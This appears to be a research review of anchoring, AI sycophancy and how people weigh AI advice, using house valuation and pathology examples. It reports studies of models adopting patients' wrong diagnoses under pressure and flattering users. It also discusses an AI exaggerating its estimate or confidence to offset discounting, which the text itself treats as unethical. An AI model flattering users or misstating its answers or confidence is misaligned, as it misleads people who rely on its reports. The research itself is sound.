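The most direct protection is to have the AI estimate the house's value from the sales before it receives the valuer's figure. It can then compare the two.

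### What happens when a patient has already named a disease

A patient's suspected disease is both an opinion and a label, and it could sway an AI as either. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) had nine models diagnose 1,391 cases from the symptoms alone. A simulated patient then pressed a belief about the cause for three turns without mentioning any new symptoms.

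When the patient named a wrong disease, the models moved it to the top of their list in 23.2% of conversations. The rate was 32.1% when the disease was a plausible wrong answer for the case. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, chosen because patients are likely to meet them in free chatbots, did better, at 10.7% and 15.7%. They also almost never accepted a disease the researchers had made up, whereas Gemma-3-27B, an open model, did so half the time.

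When simulated patients expressed mild doubt without naming a disease, the models still changed their leading diagnosis in 65% of conversations. These patients had given the models no diagnosis to anchor on, so the models were responding to the doubt itself. A patient's doubt can be a reason to check again, but without new symptoms it is weak evidence for a different disease.

Counting only the times an AI adopts the patient's belief also understates the harm, because the models often moved to a third diagnosis. On exam-style cases with a close distractor, they lost 11 to 32 percentage points of accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna each lost about 12. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning modes, and the simulated patients used more clinical language than most real patients would.

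Models may defer even more to professionals. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) varied who made a false medical claim and when, in 1.2 million trials with five open-weight models. When the user challenged a correct answer, the odds that the model gave in were 2.6 times as high for a self-described physician as for a layperson.

The timing results complicate the advice to let the AI estimate first. Models gave in 7.0% of the time when the false claim came after a correct answer, against 2.5% when it was part of the opening question. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the later challenges included only conversations that had begun with a correct answer. Still, an AI that makes an independent estimate first can be argued out of it. Valuation software could save the AI's first figure and display it next to the final one.

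In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) simulated biased patients, who favoured a wrong explanation from the start and emphasised the symptoms that fitted it, but did not leave out the contrary facts. Six models were between 7 and 39 percentage points less accurate with these patients than with unbiased ones. The models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, are old, so those figures are a poor guide to current systems, and the paper's comparison of remedies is more useful.

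| Instruction to the AI | Models that improved | Change in accuracy with biased patients |
|---|---|---|
| Consider all relevant medical aspects | 6 of 6 | +2.5 to +5.5 points |
| Look for bias in what the patient says | 4 of 6 | −2.5 to +7.8 points |
| Separate objective facts from opinions before deciding | 2 of 6 | −7.0 to +2.5 points |

The most consistent instruction is to widen the search, without mentioning bias. Widening the search may be easier for an AI than deciding which of a patient's remarks are biased.

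Zuo and colleagues got larger gains when they gave the finished conversation to a separate reasoning model, o1-mini, for the final diagnosis. Accuracy with biased patients rose by roughly 10 to 39 points for five of the six models and fell by one point for GPT-4o. Much of this gain came from o1-mini being better at diagnosis in general, since accuracy with unbiased patients rose too. The gap in accuracy between unbiased and biased patients is a fairer measure. It shrank from 39 points to 15 for GPT-3.5 Turbo but grew from 8.5 to 12.4 for GPT-4o.

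When o1-mini talked to the biased patients itself, it lost only about two points. When it read another model's conversation, the patient's belief had probably already shaped what it read, as Zuo and colleagues suggest. A second AI that checks a valuation should therefore work from the sales data rather than the chat.

### An experiment in which a flattering chatbot helped

These tests all measured what the AI said, not what a person decided after hearing it. The best experiment on how people decide after hearing the AI suggests the opposite.

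In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had about 1,500 people each make ten decisions from a set of 30. The tasks included dividing money with a stranger, investing savings, estimating a tax bill and updating a probability, and most involved real payments. For each task, people first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to a chatbot for a few minutes. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 and came in an ordinary version and a more sycophantic one, which was instructed to help people feel confident in their leaning.

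The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic too. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a given consideration when that consideration supported the user's leaning, and on average 62% of the considerations it raised supported that leaning. It also tended to agree with and flatter users in all 30 tasks.

Conlon and Schwardmann found that the ordinary chatbot brought people's choices closer together, although such a chatbot might be expected to drive them further apart. They compared the average choices of people who leaned towards a high answer with those of people who leaned towards a low one. Without a chatbot, the gap was about one standard deviation. The ordinary chatbot narrowed it by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, and both groups moved towards the middle. The estimated effect was to narrow the gap in 25 of the 30 tasks.

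Of 249 surveyed researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82% predicted that the chatbot would widen the gap, and only 10% predicted a narrowing at least as large as the actual one. The survey asked about a slightly different measure, which used people's certainty instead of their choices in three either-or tasks. On that measure the gap still narrowed, but by less (0.13 standard deviations).

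On tasks with a correct answer, people who had used the ordinary chatbot made errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller. This is better evidence of a benefit than a move towards the middle, which isn't an improvement in itself. If one person wants to give a stranger half the money and another wants to give nothing, neither has made a mistake that a compromise would fix.

In the more sycophantic version, 77% of the points supported the user's leaning, and most of the benefit disappeared. This version narrowed the gap by only 0.03 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from no effect. So extra sycophancy did harm compared with the ordinary chatbot but did not polarise people compared with no chatbot. Worryingly, it also made people more certain of their choices than the ordinary version did, while apparently reducing their errors by less.

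Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, though this difference was only marginally significant. These participants did not want more agreement than the ordinary chatbot already gave, though people may well like agreeable chatbots. The ordinary chatbot was itself somewhat more sycophantic than most of the 54 other models the researchers tested.

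The experiment had no neutral chatbot, so it can't show how much better people would have done with balanced advice. But the narrowing was larger where the chatbot raised fewer supporting points, which suggests balance would have helped. Conlon and Schwardmann also caution that sycophancy could do more harm on questions that touch people's identity or ego.

### Why both sets of findings can hold

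A reply can agree in tone and still contain information the decision-maker hadn't considered. Suppose the valuer asks about the £390,000 and the AI warmly raises three points in favour of the figure and two against. The valuer has already thought of the new kitchen, the quiet street and the garden, so hearing about them again changes little. But the valuer had forgotten the damp in the back bedroom and didn't know that a similar house nearby had sold for £345,000, so the estimate comes down even though most of the reply supports it.

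Conlon and Schwardmann offer this as one explanation of their result, and some of their data fit it. The share of supporting points better predicted how much a conversation narrowed the gap than agreement or flattery did, so content seems to have mattered more than tone. They also suggest that people may discount praise from a chatbot, or listen more readily to an advisor who is polite about their first idea.

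The studies also make different comparisons. The medical tests compare how an AI answers under pressure with how it answered before the pressure, or with how it answers a neutral patient. Conlon and Schwardmann compare people who used an AI with people who didn't. An AI could lose 12 points of accuracy when a patient insists and still be more accurate than the patient would have been alone.

The effect of adopting the starting point also depends on the type of answer. A conversation about an investment can include several considerations on each side. But when an AI must give one leading diagnosis and chooses the disease the patient wrongly suspects, the correct one moves down the list or off it. For the same reason, "£390,000 looks sound" is a worse reply than a flattering one that mentions the damp, because it gives the valuer no new information. Likewise, a physician learns nothing new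 from an AI that copies their first diagnosis, nor does a client from a human financial adviser who reinforces their error.

### When the user's starting point is the right one

Some starting points are up to the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count agreement as sycophantic only when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. An AI should accept valid claims, respect genuine preferences and acknowledge people's experiences where appropriate. Their grading scheme also treats a strong challenge to a valid claim as a mistake, so an AI can't score well just by being contrary.

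For a valuation, the AI should start from what the client wants to know. The price that would sell the house within a month differs from the price it might fetch after a year, and the AI is no better placed to say which one the client needs. It should also take seriously what the valuer has seen, such as a converted loft. But whether the house would fetch £390,000 is a question of fact, and the valuer's belief that it would is no reason for the AI to start from that figure.

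Many of a decision-maker's statements are ambiguous. "I'm comfortable with £390,000" could mean that the valuer thinks the estimate is accurate, or that the client can wait for a buyer at that price. The AI should find out which the valuer means before it agrees.

Preferences can be anchored as well. A seller who refuses to go below £390,000 may have taken that number from a neighbour's listing. The AI can plan the sale around the seller's limit and still mention that the neighbour's house has one more bedroom.

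## How far do people move when the AI gives a different answer?

An AI corrects a decision-maker by giving its own answer, but the person decides how much of it to use. Most people move part of the way towards it, usually less than halfway.

Psychologists measure the movement with a judge-advisor experiment. A person (the judge) writes down an estimate, sees somebody else's estimate (the advice) and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice, w, is the share of the distance to the advice that the person covers:

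w = (final − first) ÷ (advice − first)

Rearranging it predicts where the person will end up:

final = first + w × (advice − first)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 60% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, and an AI estimates 40%. If w, the weight the pathologist gives the AI's estimate, is 0.4, the pathologist moves 8 of the 20 percentage points, to 52%. A weight of 0 would mean ignoring the AI, and a weight of 1 would mean adopting its figure.

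### Typical weights

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 346 results from 17,296 people. On average, people moved 39% of the way to the advice. They moved 32% when the description of the advisor suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. Age, gender and culture made no detectable difference.

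The type of question mattered too, at least with a neutral advisor. People moved 35% of the way on questions with a definite answer, such as the distance between two cities, and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as stock forecasts. Valuing a house is more like forecasting a stock, so a valuer might move further than average.

The true average may be somewhat lower than 39%. Bailey and colleagues found signs of publication bias, and researchers usually record a move away from the advice as zero, which pushes the average up.

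An average weight of 0.4 on advice could mean that everyone moves 40% of the way towards it, or that four people in ten adopt it and the other six ignore it. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analysed more than 100,000 judgments from 49 studies and found that compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare. In some studies, however, people declined the advice more often than they compromised.

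### Egocentric discounting

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, attributed the low weight people give advice to egocentric discounting, the tendency to give one's own estimate more weight than its accuracy justifies. If each estimate is weighted by the inverse of its squared typical error, as with the asking price and the comparable sales, an AI as accurate as the pathologist gets a weight of 0.5, and one with half the pathologist's typical error gets 0.8. The observed average of 0.39 would be right for an advisor whose typical error is about 25% larger than one's own.

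One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not the advisor's. *Seeking advice* (Hütter and Ache, 2016) builds on this theory, which implies that an AI should give its reasons along with its number. A valuer who hears only "£350,000" knows that their own estimate reflects the kitchen and the quiet street, but not what the AI's figure is based on.

Discounting advice may also be less foolish than it looks in a laboratory. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, accepts that participants would earn more if they took more advice, but argues that too much trust can end very badly outside the laboratory. A valuer who knows nothing about an AI's record has some reason to discount its advice.

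### Do people discount an algorithm less?

People probably rely more on advice when they think it comes from an algorithm, at least in experiments. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found this pattern and named it algorithm appreciation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) gives the average weight people put on advice in that work as about 0.45, meaning they moved about 45% of the way toward it. It also cites a study of general practitioners assessing cancer risk in which the weight was about 0.54. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), a paper on AI fact-checking of health claims, reports that people discount algorithms less than they discount individuals. A talk in the same conference session as Helmer and colleagues' also reported algorithm appreciation rather than aversion.

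Other evidence suggests that people often resist an algorithm's advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, review work on algorithm aversion, a general preference for relying on humans, and note that experts in Logg and colleagues' experiments were especially inclined to follow their own judgment. They also describe a field experiment in which merchants at a car-parts retailer overrode a forecasting tool 71% of the time, which reduced profitability by nearly 6%. But the overrides helped with products whose sales were still growing, perhaps because the tool had little past data on them. The weight people give to advice on one-off laboratory questions is therefore an unreliable guide to what professionals will do with a tool at work.

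### Could the AI exaggerate to make up for the discount?

If people predictably move only 40% of the way toward an AI's answer, the AI could try to overshoot. To move the pathologist from 60% to 40%, it would have to say 10%, because 60 + 0.4 × (10 − 60) = 40.

That calculation assumes that w stays at 0.4 however extreme the advice is. *Receiving other people's advice* (Yaniv, 2004) found that the weight fell as the advice moved further from the person's first opinion, and *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) applies the same point to advice from an AI. If the weight drops to 0.2 when the AI gives 10%, the pathologist ends up at 50%, hardly better than the 52% that honest advice would have produced. Below 0.16, the exaggerated advice moves the pathologist less than the AI's real estimate would have.

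Exaggeration also goes wrong when people choose between the two numbers instead of compromising. Suppose four pathologists in ten adopt the AI's 10% and the other six keep their 60%. The average is 40%, as planned, but none of them gives that answer. The four who answer 10% place the sample below the 25% tumour content that direct DNA sequencing requires, so they might reject a usable sample.

The 10% figure is also not what the AI concluded from the image. Misstating its estimate to someone who relies on it is an ethical problem, and probably a practical one as well. *Right, No Matter Why* notes that advisors gain a good reputation slowly and can lose it after a couple of bad suggestions. A pathologist who counts the cells in a few samples and finds the AI's estimates 30 points too low will soon give less weight to its honest estimates too.

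A subtler version, exaggerating the AI's confidence while leaving its answer unchanged, worked in an experiment by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants answered questions with two options, such as which of two cities a photo showed, by moving a slider towards the answer they favoured. They then saw the AI's advice on the same slider and could adjust their position, but about half the time they left it unchanged.

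Vodrahalli and colleagues trained a model on these responses to predict how people would react to advice, then used it to choose the two settings, α and β, in this formula:

displayed log-odds = α × true log-odds + β

Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong. With both settings at 1, a true confidence of 55% would appear as 77%. When British participants were tested on two of the tasks, their final accuracy was 5.2 percentage points higher with the exaggerated confidence than with the original. The gain was 8.5 points for identifying art periods but only 1.7 for identifying cities.

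The test conditions favoured exaggerating the AI's confidence. The "AI" advice was an average of earlier participants' answers, and it was right on 78% to 90% of the questions, compared with 64% to 73% for people working alone. Getting people to rely more on a more accurate source will usually help them. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test experts or people who use the same AI for long enough to learn that it overstates its confidence. They acknowledge that the method can mislead users and say that it isn't suitable for practical use.

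### Advice for people who will follow only some of it

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet ask what an algorithm should recommend when it knows that people will follow it only part of the time. If θ is the share of the time they follow it, then:

what people do = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × existing practice

Following advice only partly is most dangerous when a plan has several steps. Suppose an algorithm recommends a new treatment that gives slightly better results than the usual one, but only if the physician also handles the next stage in an unfamiliar way. A physician who starts the treatment and then falls back on old habits may do worse than one who never started it. In one of Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's examples, existing practice scores 0.50, while the algorithm's plan scores 0.55 if people always follow it and 0.275 if they follow it half the time. The algorithm does best to recommend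 existing practice unless people follow its advice more than 90% of the time.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that when decisions don't affect one another, as with separate patients, the best advice stays the same even if people follow it only some of the time. Most tissue samples and house valuations are like this, so the AI should still say 40%. But the paper's model assumes that people either follow a recommendation or fall back on their usual practice, so it doesn't rule out a gain from exaggerating to someone who always moves partway toward the AI's answer.

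Judging by the model, an AI could adapt honestly by recommending something that people will carry out. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite work in Alibaba's warehouses, where packers often overruled an algorithm's choice of box. Researchers changed the recommendation for orders where packers were likely to overrule it, and packing time fell by 4.5%. Similarly, an AI could suggest a quick check of three nearby sales instead of a full revaluation that the valuer would skip.

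### The AI's number as a new anchor

The formula also applies when the AI is wrong. Suppose two similar groups of pathologists examine the same sample, and the AI tells one group 40% and the other 20%. With a weight of advice of 0.4, their final answers will differ by 8 points. Dividing that by the 20 points between the AI's figures gives 0.4 again, so the weight of advice is also the anchoring index of the AI's number. An index of 0.4 is not far below the average of 0.49 that Jacowitz and Kahneman found for ordinary anchors.

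Whether any of that influence is excessive depends on the AI's accuracy. If the AI is as accurate as the pathologist, a weight of 0.4 is slightly too low. If the AI's typical error is twice the pathologist's, its weight should be 0.2, and half of its influence is anchoring.

Rastogi and colleagues (2022), in *Deciding fast and slow*, treated people's reliance on AI predictions as anchoring. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, describes their two experiments in detail and disputes the label. Online workers used an AI's help to predict whether students would pass a class. The researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice questions on which it was that accurate. In the first experiment's main test, the researchers reversed eight of the AI's 36 predictions, which lowered its accuracy to 58%. Workers with more time rejected more of the reversed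 predictions, though Collins notes that the effect looks barely significant.

In the second experiment, the AI was right about 60% of the time and lacked three facts that the workers could see, including how long each student studied. When the AI was wrong, people who had it were less accurate than people who didn't, which Rastogi and colleagues took as evidence of harm from anchoring. Collins points out that people with the AI were much more accurate when it was right. Overall, the two effects roughly cancelled out. Every method that made people less likely to follow wrong advice also made them less likely to follow right advice.

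Collins argues that the workers were behaving reasonably, given what the researchers had told them. Some arithmetic supports this. Suppose a worker is right 60% of the time and believes the AI is right 85% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When the two disagree, the worker should expect the AI to be right about 79% of the time, and should therefore follow it every time. If the AI is actually 60% accurate, it will be right in only half of those cases. The fault is in the claim about accuracy, and a designer could fix it by reporting the AI's real accuracy on similar cases.

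Collins also thinks that people usually give AI too little weight. He reanalysed an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues and found that people who chose to use a statistical model, and were allowed to change ten of its forecasts, made those forecasts worse on average. He also cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone.

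His objection to the label is sound, but a person who trusts a good AI for good reasons will still adopt some of its mistakes. They can't identify which answers to doubt just by having a justified level of trust in it.

### How pathologists used an AI's cell counts

Rosbach and colleagues tested this with 28 professionals, most of them pathologists with more than 15 years of experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later they judged the same images again with a real AI's count on the screen. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made sizeable errors on the rest. In both rounds, half of the images had a ten-second countdown.

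| Condition | Average error without AI | Average error with AI | Weight on own earlier estimate | Weight on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 13.6 points | 11.7 points | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Ten seconds | 15.3 points | 12.2 points | 0.50 | 0.48 |

Over all the images, the weights were 0.55 for the pathologists' own earlier estimates and 0.44 for the AI. The AI made their estimates more accurate on average, but it also led to some errors near the 25% threshold for sequencing, where errors matter most. Rosbach and colleagues found that in 38 of the 560 assisted judgments, or about 7%, a pathologist who had first been on the correct side of the threshold followed the AI to the wrong side. Pathologists followed it from the wrong side to the correct one in only 29.

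The pathologists gave the AI less weight when its count was further from the truth than their own first estimate, although they still moved towards it. The more experienced pathologists relied on it less, which would protect them from its mistakes but could also lead them to neglect good advice.

The figure of 0.44 probably overstates the AI's influence. In an ordinary judge-advisor experiment, people revise an estimate they have just made. These pathologists looked at each image afresh after two weeks, and nobody repeated the task without the AI for comparison. On a second look, a pathologist might notice something they had missed and give a more accurate estimate, which could bring it closer to the AI's even if the AI had not influenced them. Some of the 38 harmful changes could also reflect the normal inconsistency of judging a difficult image twice.

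Pathologists gave the AI more weight under time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as stronger anchoring, which would conflict with the studies of river lengths and house cats, where time limits made no difference. But hurried pathologists were also less accurate on their own, which is a good reason to rely more on the AI. Without a time limit, they gave the AI about 0.72 times as much weight as their own estimates, and under time pressure this ratio rose to 0.96. If weights should be inversely proportional to squared error, the drop in unaided accuracy alone would raise the ratio to about 0.92, so sensible weighting could account for most of the change.

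### Before or after the person's own estimate?

A designer can show the AI's answer before the person records an estimate (AI-first) or afterwards (AI-second). At least one trial with clinicians has compared the two orders, and there are theoretical reasons to expect a difference.

With AI-second, the pathologist makes the 60% estimate before seeing the AI's, so each estimate can be used to check the other. If each has a typical error of 10 points and the errors are unrelated, their average has a typical error of about 7. Recording the pathologist's estimate also shows where the two disagree, so a laboratory could, for example, send every sample with a gap of more than 15 points to another pathologist. This works only if the AI also makes its count without using the pathologist's estimate.

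A pathologist who sees the AI's estimate of 40% first may look for the features that fit it and report 43%. Their close agreement is little evidence that either number is right, because the pathologist might have reported 23% if the AI had estimated 20%. Researchers also can't calculate a weight of advice, because the pathologist made no estimate before seeing the AI's.

AI-second also has drawbacks. It takes longer, and someone who has just committed to 60% may defend it, which would worsen egocentric discounting. It also doesn't protect the first estimate from earlier anchors, because the valuer who writes down £390,000 before seeing the AI's figure has still seen the asking price. And when an AI is much more accurate than its user, AI-first may give better answers because the user strays less from the AI's number.

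### Can the wording change the answer?

So far the advice has been a number, but a chatbot usually gives paragraphs of explanation. *Right, No Matter Why* notes that people follow confident advice more willingly, so a chatbot's wording could change how much weight people give the same answer.

In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave questions from the US medical licensing exam to 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. After answering, participants read an analysis by one of eight language models, all from 2025 or earlier, and could then change their answers. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. On average across the models, people changed a right answer to a wrong one in 2.81% of cases. This rate was zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.4% for GPT-5.1 and 6.6% for the worst of the small open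 models.

Some people switched from a right answer to a wrong one after reading an AI analysis that had reached the right answer. Among people who were right at first, 5.6% switched to a wrong answer after reading a correct analysis, compared with 10.3% after reading an incorrect one. One participant gave up a correct answer about cervical cancer after fixating on a phrase about the cell cycle. In another case, the patient had earwax but reported hearing well. The AI suggested that the wax might be contributing to undiagnosed hearing loss, and the participant abandoned a correct answer for fear of missing hearing loss.

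Cheng and colleagues link such cases to anchoring and to loss aversion (giving losses more weight than equal gains). Participants' own most common explanation, given in 59% of the cases that the researchers classified, was that they had deferred to the AI as a reliable or expert source. They wrote these explanations after learning the correct answers, so hindsight may have influenced what they wrote.

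This part of the study can't separate the effect of wording from the effect of content, because the models' answers differed in both facts and phrasing. The remark about hearing loss introduced a new possibility, and a blander mention of it might have had the same effect. To isolate wording, Cheng and colleagues gave every model the same facts to present. They then had another language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, read each version and answer the question twice, once told to reason by the rules of probability and once told to imitate human biases.

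The biased reader was less accurate than the rational reader when small models chose the wording. With Llama 3.1 8B's wording, the biased reader's accuracy was 74.0% and the rational reader's was 80.1%. With the larger models' wording, there was no significant gap. When the models could choose their own facts, the biased reader was less accurate with all eight models, and the gap was 3 points with GPT-5.1.

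Simulated readers are weak evidence about real ones, since DeepSeek-V3.1 was instructed to act out biases. But if people respond similarly, a developer using a large model should worry more about which facts it presents than about its phrasing.

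## Do warnings and questions work as well as a direct answer?

A flag avoids the main risk of a correction, because a valuer can't become anchored to a figure that the AI never gives. But it also gives the valuer less information, and some flags give almost none.

### Five kinds of flag

The table lists flags from the weakest to the strongest.

| Flag | What the AI might write | What the valuer then has to do |
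|---|---|---|
| General warning | "Early figures can distort later judgments." | Work out which figure matters, which way it pulls and how strongly |
| Named bias | "The asking price may have pulled your estimate up." | Work out how strongly it pulls |
| Open question | "What is your estimate based on?" | Think of something new |
| Request for reasons | "What suggests that £400,000 is too high?" | Find facts that count against the anchor |
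| Required step | "Enter a value based on the sales alone before you continue." | Do the step properly instead of typing something to get past it |

Different theories of anchoring imply that different flags would work best. If people stop adjusting from the asking price too soon, naming the bias could be enough. If the asking price brings to mind facts that support it, an open question may only bring up the same facts again, and asking for reasons against the price should work better.

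A required step makes sense under the scale-distortion theory if it changes the units, and under the noise theory if it makes the valuer go through the sales. If the valuer treats the price as a hint about the value, any of these flags should also explain where the price came from.

### Warnings

Wilson and colleagues (1996) tested warnings by asking 408 students how many physicians the local phone book listed, a subject the students knew little about. Students in the anchored groups copied down an ID number of about 1,930 and compared it with the number of physicians. Students in most of these groups also read a warning that a number in one's head can influence later answers, and some warnings included the direction of the influence. Every anchored group gave significantly higher estimates than students with no anchor, who averaged 219. The warned groups' estimates did not differ significantly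 from those of the unwarned anchored group.

Judging by the averages, students seem to have corrected their estimates in the direction the warning suggested, but by too little. One group averaged 745 before reading any warning, while the groups that had read in advance that large numbers raise estimates averaged about 510. Students who had read, wrongly, that large numbers lower estimates averaged 641.

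That is understandable, since nobody had told them how large the effect was. They also thought the anchor influenced other people more than themselves, rating its influence at 5.53 for others and 5.23 for themselves on a nine-point scale where 5 meant no effect. Those who reported no influence on themselves still averaged 365. A valuer who reads "early figures can distort later judgments" may well agree and still leave the £390,000 figure unchanged.

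Replications have not supported the idea that warnings work better on anchors people come up with themselves, such as last year's rate multiplied by the floor area. Epley and Gilovich (2005), in *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring*, argued that people adjust away from such anchors deliberately, so a warning could make them try harder. Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024) found no evidence that forewarning changed anchoring, whether people generated the anchor or were given it. Their paper, *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*, is the published version of the three replications with 657 people. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* lists another replication, by Kroworsch and colleagues (2021), which found evidence against the idea.

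Warnings about an AI's mistakes have worked better. Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments, set in a medical context, in which such warnings made people less likely to take on the AI's biases. Some participants learned what percentage of the AI's recommendations were wrong. That is probably more useful than "you may be anchored", because people can use an error rate to judge roughly how much to trust the source.

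### Asking for reasons against the anchor

In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) tested consider-the-opposite on 60 car mechanics and dealers at work, all with more than five years' experience. An experimenter showed each of them a ten-year-old Opel Kadett and asked whether a small dent was worth repairing. He said he thought the car should sell for 2,800 German marks, or in other cases 5,000, and asked whether that was too high or too low. Then he asked for the expert's own estimate.

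Before half of the experts gave their estimates, the experimenter told them that a friend had thought the experimenter's figure too high (or too low, if it was 2,800) and asked them for arguments against that figure.

| Question before the estimate | Average after 5,000 marks | Average after 2,800 marks | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,563 | 2,520 | 0.47 |
| What argues against this price? | 3,130 | 2,783 | 0.16 |

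One question, which takes perhaps a minute to answer, cut the anchoring index by two thirds. If it worked as well on house valuations, two groups of valuers shown asking prices of £300,000 and £400,000 would differ by £16,000 in their valuations instead of £47,000.

This evidence is thin, with only 15 experts in each cell of the table and a reduction that was only just statistically significant. The friend's remark also gave the experts a second opinion and indicated which way to move, so some of the effect may have come from the remark rather than the reasons. Mussweiler and colleagues did find that experts who listed more reasons against the 5,000-mark anchor tended to give lower estimates, though the correlation was weak. They found no such relationship for the 2,800-mark anchor, where experts could think of only 1.33 reasons on average.

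Reducing anchoring didn't clearly make the estimates more accurate either. An independent expert thought a dealer would pay 3,300 marks for the car and sell it for 4,500. Listing reasons brought both groups' average estimates closer to 3,300, but it moved the average of the experts who had heard 5,000 further from 4,500.

In a second experiment, Mussweiler and colleagues asked 31 students how likely certain political events were, such as Chancellor Kohl winning the next German election, after comparing the probability with 20% or 80%. Some students first listed three reasons why the event would happen, some listed three reasons why it wouldn't, and the rest listed none. Reasons for the event raised estimates and reasons against it lowered them, whichever anchor the student had seen. Listing reasons did not significantly change the gap between estimates made after the high and low anchors.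 So consider-the-opposite may leave the anchor's effect intact and add a separate effect in the other direction.

The push may not be the right size. Without reasons, students who saw 80% gave estimates 0.76 standard deviations higher than those who saw 20%. When the reasons opposed the anchor, students who saw 80% gave estimates 0.38 standard deviations *lower*. With about ten students in each group, that overshoot could be chance, but it is also what we would expect if the anchor and the reasons act separately.

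This matters most when the first estimate was right. Mussweiler and colleagues warn that people who wrongly suspect a bias may correct for an influence that doesn't exist. If the valuer has seen the converted loft and the AI asks only why £390,000 might be too high, the valuer could abandon a good estimate. An AI that isn't sure whether the estimate is too high or too low could ask what might make the house worth less and what might make it worth more. That would be safer, but probably less effective against a real anchor.

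The best evidence that debiasing works comes from *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, the preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, where it reduced anchoring. Several other things a software designer might try had little or no effect. One was a page break between the anchor and the estimate, so moving the asking price to an earlier screen probably won't help a valuer who has already read it. Another was directional information, which tells people which side of the anchor the answer is on. In the studies pooled by *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, this information was associated with smaller anchoring effects, but the experiment is better evidence. The experiment's finding on directional information also makes it somewhat less likely that the friend's remark explains the whole result with the car experts.

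### Forcing people to think first

A valuer can ignore a question, so some designs make the thinking compulsory. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where they include checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis. In AI advisors, forcing functions typically delay the advice or require people to commit to a judgment before seeing it.

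Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, brought the idea into research on AI advice. With 199 participants, they compared three forcing designs with two designs that explained the AI's recommendation, and with no AI. People often accept an AI's suggestion when it is wrong, and the forcing designs reduced this significantly more than the explanations did. Participants disliked the designs that helped them most, and the benefit went mainly to people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking.

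Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on defending chatbot users against manipulation, cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition. The paper also cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone.

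That second finding suggests an easy way to improve most flags. The AI can open the three closest sales next to the question instead of asking the valuer to reconsider the sales.

Giving only part of the reasoning seems to work less well than giving all of it. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two studies in which people received an AI's suggested solution with no explanation, a partial one or a full one. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations, which were meant to make people think, reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

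*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) tested a design that never gives an answer. In the study, 290 people judged whether a given theme was present among 16 words, some of them misleading. One group had no AI, three groups got a recommendation in some form, and one group could explore the evidence and its uncertainty without a recommendation. The AI was right 70% of the time.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who explored the evidence took 48.5 seconds per judgment on average, against 28.9 seconds for those who got a bare recommendation, so the extra thinking cost time and bought no accuracy. Benk and Miller argue that it bought something else. They measured how much evidence people required before accepting a theme:

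criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve. A criterion of 0 is neutral, and a higher criterion means people need more evidence. Recommendations lowered the criterion by 0.19 to 0.34, while exploration without a recommendation left it about the same as with no AI. People who knew more about the task were no better protected.

The baseline criterion was 1.16, so people were very reluctant to accept a theme, and the recommendations moved them slightly towards neutral. Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias, but whether it is harmful depends on which mistake is worse. A lower threshold is a serious problem in a criminal investigation, where a false match could implicate an innocent person. A valuer has no such threshold and might reasonably prefer the faster tool.

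These studies mostly concern people who follow an AI too readily, which is a different problem from a valuer already being anchored by the asking price. For example, Röseler and colleagues found no evidence that need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking, affected people's susceptibility to ordinary anchors.

### An experiment with answers and questions side by side

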